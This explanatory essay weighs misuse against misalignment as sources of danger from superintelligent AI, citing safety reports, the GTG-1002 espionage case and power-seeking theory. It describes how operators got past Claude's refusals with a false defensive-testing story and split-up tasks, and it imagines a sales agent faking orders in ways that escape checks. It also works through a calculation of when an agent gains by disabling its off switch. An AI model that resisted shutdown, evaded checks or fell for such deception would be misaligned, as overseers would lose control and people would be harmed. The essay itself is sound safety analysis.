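# Would a superintelligent AI be dangerous only if people misused it, or also through its own goals?

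## What the question asks: misuse, accident and loss of control

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, planning, programming and persuasion. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one. Many researchers think one could be dangerous, but people disagree about where the danger would come from. Some think it would come only from people, such as terrorists or dictators, who used the system to harm others. Others think the system itself could also be dangerous, because it might pursue a goal that nobody gave it.

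If misuse is the only danger, no AI system, however capable, will cause a catastrophe unless some person wants the harm. The other view is that a sufficiently capable system could also cause a catastrophe that no person wanted, by pursuing goals that neither its developers nor its users intended.

Someone who thinks a superintelligent AI could also be dangerous through its own goals can accept every warning about misuse. Both sides expect criminals to use AI systems, so news that some have robbed a bank with one's help is no evidence against this view. Refuting it would require showing that highly capable systems will not acquire unintended aims, that they could not act on them, or that people would catch them in time. Evidence of misuse may even support the view slightly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues,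 2026) points out that persuasion and autonomous replication (a system's ability to copy itself onto new computers) matter to both dangers. Similarly, a system skilled enough to break into a power company for a criminal is skilled enough to do so for aims of its own, though the two sides disagree about whether it ever would.

Some accidents fit neither claim. Suppose an AI agent running a power grid has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out by overloading it. Nobody wanted the blackout, and the agent wasn't pursuing an unintended goal. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use this example in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from Google DeepMind, and call it a mistake. They think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to do severe harm, because ordinary engineering practices, such as testing, work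 well against them. Still, a big enough accident would show that misuse isn't the only danger, without being evidence that an AI's own goals are dangerous.

### One harm, three causes

Suppose the owner of an online shop gives an AI assistant access to customer accounts and tells it to raise the quarter's sales figure. The assistant is an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards an objective with little or no human direction at each step. By the end of the quarter, the sales figure has risen, and the assistant has charged four hundred customers for goods they didn't order.

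Perhaps the owner told the assistant to invent the orders, and it did. This is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm.

Or perhaps the payment page was slow, and the assistant's software treated each delay as a failure and resubmitted the order. That would be a malfunction, because the assistant's behaviour wasn't aimed at charging people twice, and the problem ends when a programmer repairs the page.

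The owner may also be honest and the software may work. The assistant tries discounts, then emails, and then finds that an invented order raises the figure just as much as a real one. It enters the invented ones as telephone orders, which the accounts department rarely checks. When the department starts checking, the assistant switches to renewing lapsed subscriptions without asking. It keeps finding ways to raise the figure, and in this sense a higher figure is its "goal", meaning an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards. Checkmate is a chess program's goal in the same sense. Having such a goal doesn't require consciousness or malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, similarly defines even "deception" by a system's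 observable outputs and their effects.

The honest owner's problem is misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. He wanted a thriving business but gave the assistant a number that stood in for one. Researchers call this goal misspecification. They call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what its designers meant the measure to capture. A system can also learn the wrong aim when nobody chose a bad number. If the assistant trained only in shops where every sale pleased the customer, it might learn to pursue sales rather than satisfied customers, and nobody would see the difference until it worked somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

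Published definitions don't match these terms exactly, so people often misunderstand one another. Bengio and colleagues put loss of control in their chapter on malfunctions, because they use "malfunction" for any failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user's act against the developer's intent, which leaves out a developer or government that builds a system to do harm. The wider sense used above includes harm intended by anyone. Shah and colleagues also warn that real cases will combine these categories, and imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

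### What it is to lose control

In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define control over a system as the ability to influence its behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. They define loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, they say, the systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed them where they have enough access to do damage.

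An AI system's propensity to undermine human control could come from misalignment or from a person. Somebody might instruct a system to undermine control out of malice, because they think less human control over AI would be good, or because they have grown attached to the system and want to free it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes both intentional and accidental scenarios, and mentions people who deliberately release highly autonomous systems. "Loss of control" therefore covers more than the danger from a system's own goals. Cases where someone wants to free a system are hard to classify as either misuse or the result of the system's own goals, because that person may not want what the system does next.

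Loss of control is active when systems work against human oversight, for instance by disabling monitoring, hiding what they have done or resisting shutdown. The usual reason for expecting this of a misaligned system is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Loss of control is passive when people hand over decisions until they can no longer supervise them, even if the system never resists. For example, a bank might let a model set credit limits because its rivals do. If the model performed well, the staff who could check its work might leave, and ten years later nobody at the bank could tell a good decision from a bad one.

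There is some evidence of the early stages of passive loss of control. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% within three months after AI support was introduced. They also cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. These effects are far smaller than a society being unable to take back control of its decisions, and Bengio and colleagues call such society-wide effects highly speculative.

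How bad does it have to get before the phrase applies? Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, went through 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They rank events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way), and get three degrees:

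- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The dividing line is about $1.4 billion of damage, which they took from a US government list of national-level threats and adjusted for inflation. One of their examples is OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something for a user who had told it only to find the cheapest option.
- *Bounded loss of control* does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to pull the systems offline.
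- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent. Human extinction is the standard example.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were classed as bounded, four as strict and none as deviation. Stix and colleagues conclude that deviation should not count as loss of control, which seems right, because otherwise the term would cover even a shopping agent that disobeyed an instruction. The boundaries are less precise than the dollar figures suggest. Because they lacked better data, Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for severity and for persistence, so readers can't use their chart to distinguish a severe event that ends quickly from a milder one that nobody can stop. They also leave out disempowerment, a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, with or without deaths, because they find it too uncertain. The degrees rank scenarios by outcome, whatever the cause.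 Stix and colleagues think that either misalignment or "pure malfunctions" could set off a catastrophe, so solving alignment would not by itself remove the danger.

All of these definitions concern control over AI systems. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that people mainly care about a different kind of control, which they define as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose this kind of control without any AI gaining it. They would lose control of their food supply, for example, if badly coordinated ordering software emptied the supermarkets. Chin and colleagues add that this can happen with AI far less capable than a superintelligence, and that such losses have been possible for a long time. Their definition covers harms that people would miss if they looked only for AI systems that rebel. But it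 also makes loss of control a common event, and it doesn't support the "own goals" view, because such disruption can happen without any AI aiming for it.

### Aligned to whom, and controlled by whom

It is tempting to treat "aligned", "controlled" and "safe" as the same thing, but they come apart in both directions.

A system can be misaligned and still under control. If a person must approve the sales assistant's actions before they take effect, an arrangement called a human in the loop, that person can stop its invented orders, even though the assistant still pursues the wrong outcome. According to Uuk and colleagues, developers can control a system that robustly pursues what they intend, but such alignment is not necessary for control, since sufficient safety measures might hold a system that is not aligned. They add that researchers dispute whether any measures would be sufficient for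 a highly capable system, and much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over this question.

A system can also be perfectly aligned with its owner and still endanger everyone else. This is central to the argument of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) in *Misalignment or misuse?*. A system powerful enough to dominate humanity may take over for purposes of its own if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned, whoever directs it could take over instead. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that misuse on this scale depends on alignment, because a would-be dictator cannot use a system that does not reliably do what he wants. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, but they regard this as a trade-off rather than an inescapable dilemma, since some approaches need not increase it.

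Someone who fears misuse of a superintelligence already accepts that it could overpower everyone else at its owner's command, so they can't dismiss the danger from its own goals by doubting its power. The open questions are whether the system would ever use that power without a command, and whether anyone could prevent that.

### Judging a system that does not exist yet

Nobody can observe a superintelligence, so present systems provide only indirect evidence about one. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the evidence so far as evidence about component capabilities, not evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control. Bengio and colleagues likewise see only early signs.

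Uuk and colleagues graded that evidence. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that a system would need to escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They checked whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. Their overall grade was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The studies did worst on realism, and none earned a high mark for carrying over to real use. The sample stops at systems from mid-2025, which are well behind current ones.

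Unrealistic tests can mislead in either direction. A model that misbehaves in a contrived test might never do so in real use, and one that behaves well might have done so because it recognised the test, an ability called evaluation awareness. Researchers disagree about how far models have this ability. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues find that the evidence leans slightly against models having the broader property of situational awareness, partly because test results could reflect memorised text rather than self-knowledge.

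Only part of an incident, experiment or imagined scenario may therefore be relevant to the dispute, and three questions help identify that part.

Did any person want the harm? If so, the case is one of misuse, and it leaves the "own goals" claim untouched.

The aim behind the harm may have come from an instruction, from training, or from a legitimate instruction that the system carried out by means nobody wanted, as with the assistant's telephone orders. There may also have been no aim, in which case the harm was an accident.

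An unintended aim does little damage if people can notice it and switch the system off. But even if they can do this with a present-day system, they may not be able to with a superintelligence. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap in ability between the system and its overseer widens, and they do not plan to rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems.

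## The misuse case: a spying campaign that people directed and AI carried out

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic said in a shorter announcement that it had high confidence in this attribution, but neither document gives the evidence. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking, according to a New York Times report cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

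The group went after about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. (CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* gives the number of breaches as at least 30, apparently by counting every target as a victim.)

The operators got Claude to do this by lying to it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so they claimed to work for a genuine security firm that was carrying out defensive tests. They also split the attack into small technical jobs that each looked harmless alone. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that Logan Graham, who runs a team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told a congressional hearing that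 the operators had not compromised the company or the model's internal code.

Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weak points, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People kept these decisions:

- which organisations to attack
- whether to go from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them
- whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network
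- which data to take and keep

### How much of the work the AI did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. It is unclear what the percentage measures. It refers to "tactical" work in the full report, to the campaign as a whole in the announcement, and to the human tasks that an effective attack requires in Graham's testimony at the hearing. Anthropic inferred the figure from the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second.

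Other ways of measuring people's share of the work give very different answers. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. That person did roughly 4% of the work measured by time, but people made nearly all the decisions about whom to attack and what to steal.

Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but nothing in the report suggests that Claude was pursuing some other aim when it made them.

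Several security experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card calling the report a "marketing stunt". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Others objected to the word "autonomous". In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said that people had supervised the critical decisions and that ordinary scripts could have saved similar amounts of labour. The US House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) described the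 campaign as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the published facts better than most of the headlines did.

Some people were worried despite these doubts. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, agreed that the attacks were trivial, but told Live Science he found it scary how far the AI had coordinated them by itself. In Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), John Watters, head of the security firm iCounter, called the campaign "simply the tip of the iceberg".

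The disagreement matters for judging how much AI adds to the danger from spies and criminals. The sceptics have a point there, because the 80–90% figure rests on Anthropic's analysis of its own records. A later campaign also supports them. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security company's research team, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose AI agent searched for targets and started attacks without human intervention, but the confirmed impact came from manual hacking. Whether the spying campaign was misuse is much easier to settle, because none of these critics suggests that Claude chose the victims, and a lower figure for its share of the work would only make the people more responsible.

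### Whether an obedient model is enough

According to Anthropic, GTG-1002 was well resourced and professional. Many people worry more about an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon and has a model willing to explain how. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this worry in a laboratory.

They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no large language models (LLMs, AI systems like Claude). The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters meant to catch dangerous requests and answers) turned off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together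 resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models did (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

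At the observed completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so 5.2% against 6.6% does not prove that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but far fewer people finished. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

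However, making a real weapon would be harder than the trial in some ways. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, errors that a novice could not easily spot.

The trial's most important limit is that participants used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. The trial is evidence that in 2025 a cooperative model did not make up for a user's lack of laboratory skill. A superintelligence would presumably not give its user a wrong DNA sequence, and before long it might not need the user to do the laboratory work.

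### The case for worrying about misuse first

People who want to do terrible things already exist, whereas an unintended goal would first have to arise in training and survive testing. Anthropic alone keeps finding people who misuse its models. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, has an entry for the GTG-1002 report (2025) that now also lists Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, with 37 "GTG" labels beside that report. The labels don't show how much harm any of these actors did. People who misuse AI need only a capable system that does as it is told, even if it has no goals of its own. They also don't need a superintelligence, so the danger from them would come earlier.

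An essay from before the release of GPT-4, *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, makes this argument. (The high-order bit of a binary number is the digit that matters most.) Its author expects gradual progress towards human-level AI, with each new capability reaching a research group first and everybody else soon after. In the essay's example, OpenAI prevented users of its image generator DALL-E from making pornography or pictures of famous people, but these were among the first things people made with Stable Diffusion, a freely available system released later. The author thinks that people will likewise try to use a very capable but not yet superhuman system for revenge, terrorism or manipulating elections, because some people always attempt such things.

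The essay also responds to an estimate by the Future Fund, a charitable funder, which had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if somebody builds human-level AI by 2070. The author replies that humanity will face that danger only if it first survives the deliberate misuse of weaker systems, so the 15% should apply only to futures in which it does. In the discussion below the essay, the author puts the overall risk from misalignment "well below 5%". This adjustment alone would bring the risk under 5% only if humanity had less than a one-in-three chance of surviving the earlier misuse. The author thinks the risk could also be lower because work against misuse might make alignment easier, or because the trouble misuse causes might slow AI research.

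One reader objected that misuse of weaker AI systems could prevent the later problem of a misaligned superintelligence only if it ended or crippled civilisation. This seems right, because a misaligned superintelligence could still follow a decade of AI-assisted crime, awful as that decade would be.

A good solution to misuse might help prevent unintended harm, but it wouldn't be enough. The essay's other main claim is that solving misuse would almost certainly solve unintended harm too, because a system that refuses a cunning criminal would surely also avoid harm that nobody asked for. But the honest shop owner asked his sales assistant for a higher sales figure, and even a perfect filter against malicious requests would have let that request through. He needed a system that didn't invent orders.

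The author accepts that "alignment is not unimportant" and argues only that misuse should come first. That is much easier to defend than the claim that misuse is the only danger.

### What an obedient superintelligence would do for its owners

The misuse-first view is more alarming when the system is a superintelligence. GTG-1002 still needed people to run its campaign, but Anthropic thinks attackers can now use AI agents to do the work of whole teams of experienced hackers. The fewer people an attacker needs, the fewer there are who might refuse or tell the police. If AI could also replace soldiers, officials and scientists, a small group could do things that today require thousands of people to cooperate.

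Simon Friederich, in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (2023), argues that people with a near-monopoly on such a system might have far more power than any present technology provides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who take up his argument and a similar one by Yum (2024), think the owners could seize control openly or secretly, or manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders. They find it plausible that no human can be trusted with that much power. Sharing access more widely doesn't obviously help, since anyone with access could then try to subjugate the rest.

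Friederich's argument is partly about what "aligned" means. If a fully aligned system tries to do whatever its operators want, it will also try to do something monstrous when they want that. More precisely, developers align a system to some group of people, and its goals give no weight to anyone outside that group.

Developers would then seem to risk a takeover whether alignment failed or succeeded. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung deny that this is an inescapable dilemma, for several reasons:

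- The group could include everyone whose interests count morally. Then nobody is left outside it for the system to disregard.
- Alignment comes in degrees. A system might share human aims closely enough not to seize power, yet still be of little use to a would-be dictator. (It could also go the other way, with a system that is aligned enough to misuse and still likely to take over.)
- Some systems match their operators' present wishes but do not follow later changes. Those are harder to use for a long, changing plan, though they may drift into misalignment as the operators' wishes change.
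- Some misaligned systems may be less dangerous than others. A system with a limited goal, or one that follows habits instead of making plans, may have less reason to seize power.

These show that the trade-off can be avoided in principle. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that, in practice, several common techniques lower the risk from an AI's own goals while raising the risk of misuse. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and can also alter a model's internal activity directly to make it more honest or more obliging. Both methods give developers finer control over what the system does, and work just as well for a developer with bad intentions. Training a system to accept correction from people has the same drawback, because whoever can correct it can also give it a new goal.

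Developers try to train AI systems to refuse bad orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that training will teach a system to follow complicated instructions but not to refuse reliably, and this is roughly what happened with Claude in 2025. It was obedient and skilled enough to be useful to spies, and they could talk it out of its objections. A superintelligence with a firm goal of resisting misuse might be much harder to fool, but its owners would also have trouble correcting it if its idea of misuse was wrong.

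How bad the trade-off gets depends on who has access to the system and under what rules. If a company publishes a model's weights, for example, anyone with enough computing power can retrain it to remove its refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect some measures to reduce both risks, such as slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and making companies liable for harm. They also suggest that technical research on keeping a system's behaviour stable under attack might avoid the trade-off. They examined only a few techniques and admit that the matter is speculative. Still, their position is more convincing than the strict dilemma, which relies on a very narrow idea of whom a system could be aligned with.

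### What follows for "only misuse"

People wanted the harm in the GTG-1002 case. They picked the victims and approved the thefts. (The biology trial doesn't raise the question, since nobody in it wanted to hurt anyone.)

The aim also came from people. Claude chose many of the intermediate steps, such as which passwords to try where, but it did so to finish jobs that the operators had set, and they had given it a false account of what the jobs were for.

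Anthropic noticed the campaign and stopped it, at least on its own service. Over ten days it banned accounts and warned the affected organisations. By then the group had broken into several of them, and Anthropic saw signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, who could carry on without Claude. Anthropic could cut the attackers off because the model ran on its servers and didn't resist. A superintelligence might run elsewhere or resist being cut off.

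The case therefore shows that people can use a capable and fairly obedient AI system to do harm, but it does not show that AI systems do harm only when people direct them to. The Anthropic team that found GTG-1002 investigates misuse, so its reports will mostly describe misuse whether or not AI systems ever do harm without being directed to. A fair test would need cases in which nobody asked for the harm, and the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face is a candidate. It would also need a reason to expect, or not to expect, that a far more capable system would seek power without being told to.

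## The argument that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

In the best-known version of this argument, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro claimed that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives" unless their designers explicitly counteract them. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) condenses the reasoning: a robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play once somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on.

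Nobody in the example wants to cause harm, and the robot's goal includes nothing about survival, computers or people. Any danger therefore comes from how the robot pursues that goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the argument into two theses in his paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and developed them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The second, instrumental convergence, is that the same means would help achieve many different goals. Together they suggest that people can't count on a superintelligence to have good goals, and that a harmless-looking goal might not make it safe.

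### Would a superintelligence outgrow a foolish goal?

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A system could have a great deal of this skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely a real superintelligence is to have a bad goal. It implies that high intelligence alone wouldn't guarantee a good one.

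Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say a superintelligence would need general intelligence to be beyond human control, and that this covers every human cognitive ability, including moral reasoning. But they think the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. A system with general intelligence could also consider whether its goal was worth having. Häggström (2021) summarises and answers this objection in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

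Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent system that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose that the system might realise it can't win if someone turns it off, or even that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never realise that killing all humans is bad.

Häggström replies that the AI could certainly consider changing its goal, but it would need some standard for comparing goals, and the only standard it has is its present goal. He imagines a system that maximises paperclips and considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It works out which choice would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is nearly always to keep the goal it has. He allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the system changes its goal, and promises to maintain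 a mountain of paperclips if it does. The system would then agree to change, because that would lead to more paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the system couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a system which changed its goal for that reason would never have had paperclip maximisation as its goal. His answer is consistent, but partly true by definition. It shows that a pure paperclip maximiser would keep its goal, but not whether anyone will ever build a system with such a fixed goal.

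Häggström also admits that if there are objective moral truths, some questions remain open, such as whether any mind that fully understood them would want to act on them. Bostrom replies that a system might lack whatever faculty this requires and still be extremely good at planning. Müller and Cannon have found a real ambiguity, but their argument would be reassuring only if moral understanding reliably changed what an agent did, and even in people it often doesn't.

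### A calculation about the off switch

Bostrom lists five intermediate goals that would help with a wide range of final goals:

- staying in operation
- keeping the same final goals
- becoming better at thinking
- developing better technology
- gaining resources

The first is the easiest to calculate. Suppose an AI agent is cataloguing a museum's collection and values finishing the catalogue at V. It would finish with probability p if people left it running, but there is a probability q that they will switch it off first. It can prevent this, for example by disabling the switch, but would lose value c by doing so.

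If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected value is (1 − q) × p × V, because it can only finish if nobody switches it off. If it disables the switch, its expected value is p × V − c. The second figure is larger when

q × p × V > c.

Suppose V is 100, p is 0.9, q is 0.1 and c is 2. (The units are arbitrary.) Leaving the switch alone is worth 81 and disabling it is worth 88, so an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected value will disable it. The agent values its own survival only as a way to finish the catalogue, and it doesn't need to fear death or dislike the museum's staff to make this choice.

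The result depends on how long the agent's task lasts. If the agent has only five minutes of work left, the chance that somebody will switch it off in that time may be one in a thousand. Disabling the switch then gains it only 0.09, which is less than the 2 it would lose by doing so. If its goal is instead to keep the catalogue up to date forever, somebody will almost certainly switch it off eventually, so q is close to 1 and disabling the switch gains it nearly 90.

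The agent may also lose more by interfering. If c were 20, the original agent would leave the switch alone. People can also discourage interference by watching for it. If there is a chance r that they catch the agent disabling the switch and shut it down before it finishes, the condition becomes (q − r) × p × V > c. With r at 0.2, disabling the switch is worth 70 and leaving it alone is still worth 81. The agent would therefore leave the switch alone even if it didn't care what the staff wanted. But a more capable agent might be harder to catch, and a lower r alone could lead it to disable the switch.

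Finally, the agent might value obeying people. Suppose it counts disobedience as a loss of 10. It would now lose 12 in total and gain 9 by disabling the switch, so it obeys. If the task becomes ten times as important, the gain rises to 90 and it disobeys. A sufficiently important task can therefore outweigh a fixed preference for obedience. Designers would need to make the preference grow with the importance of the task, or give the agent a rule that it never trades away. They would also have to build that preference or rule into the system reliably, and training can produce goals that nobody intended.

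### From staying on to taking over

Disabling an off switch is far less extreme than taking over the world. The museum's agent already has a 90% chance of finishing if people leave it running, so extra resources could raise the expected value of its work by at most 10. If the agent had to fight all of humanity to get them, the gain would hardly be worth it.

Sharadin (2024), as summarised by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, makes a more general version of this objection. He argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. An agent may do better with some power than with none, but it doesn't follow that it would do better with enormous power than with a moderate amount. Trying to disempower humanity also has expected downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in his support that specialised methods often work better than general ones. For instance, the museum's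 agent would probably gain more from learning about Greek pottery than from capturing a power station.

They reply that the costs might be very small for a system far more capable than people. They also argue that some goals are open-ended. "Have fun tonight" can be completed by morning, but "maximise pleasure" has no limit in time or space, so extreme power would help with it more than moderate power. They think developers have strong incentives to build systems with such goals. An agent could also use specialised methods and seek power at the same time, much as people drink water to stay alive and look after their health in other ways too.

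Bostrom thinks even a limited goal might not be safe. In a footnote, he considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that it had counted correctly, and then check again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing more useful to do.

The argument depends heavily on that condition. If the drawbacks of gaining resources even slightly outweigh the value of another check, the agent stops. Bostrom himself says that gaining resources may not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to do it or that face equally powerful rivals. Sharadin's objection therefore seems right about many limited goals, but much weaker for a system that has an open-ended goal and could take over with little effort or risk. The claim that almost any goal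 gives a reason to seek power is too strong without these conditions.

Gallow (2024) also argues that instrumental convergence is weaker than its supporters claim. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer him only in a footnote, saying that he mostly considers single decisions, while dangerous behaviour would involve a sequence of them. This matters because money, for example, is useful to someone who will make a thousand purchases but not to someone whose only choice is a dessert from a free buffet. But their answer doesn't establish how strongly a long sequence of decisions would favour seeking power.

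### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of states and actions that lead from one state to another, sometimes by chance. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

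They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the most reward the agent can expect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can't affect. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit when the agent gives great weight to the distant future.

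A state gives an agent more power when it offers more options. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can either stay where it is for good or move to one other state that it can never leave, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

Shutdown is a state the agent can't leave. Imagine an agent that will end up permanently shut down, in a library or in a garden. The rewards for these outcomes are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the best policy avoids it. With a thousand outcomes instead of three, shutdown would have the highest reward in only one of every thousand orders.

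Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. They compared sets of outcomes in which such an agent could end up. If one set contains a copy of another, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set, under certain conditions on the environment. One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, in which the player loses when a ghost catches him. Losing immediately leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Under most reward functions, the best policy therefore avoids immediate death, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's normal score.

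Turner and colleagues use "most" in a special sense. They take any reward function and consider every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states. At least half of the reshuffled versions favour the side with more options, or are indifferent. Half is a weak guarantee, but a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the fraction to three-quarters in a small example and suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

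These fractions don't measure the chance that a real AI system will seek power, because developers don't pick reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that it may still be hard to write a reward function that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

The theorem also applies only to optimal policies in finite worlds where the agent can see the whole state. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and most real tasks involve hidden information. A trained system may not pursue the reward its developers used to train it. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to more realistic cases, but they say they haven't proved that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

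Having many options is also different from having power over people. Turner and colleagues don't yet have a formal account of when an agent that seeks options for itself will take them away from others. Sometimes seeking power isn't useful. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

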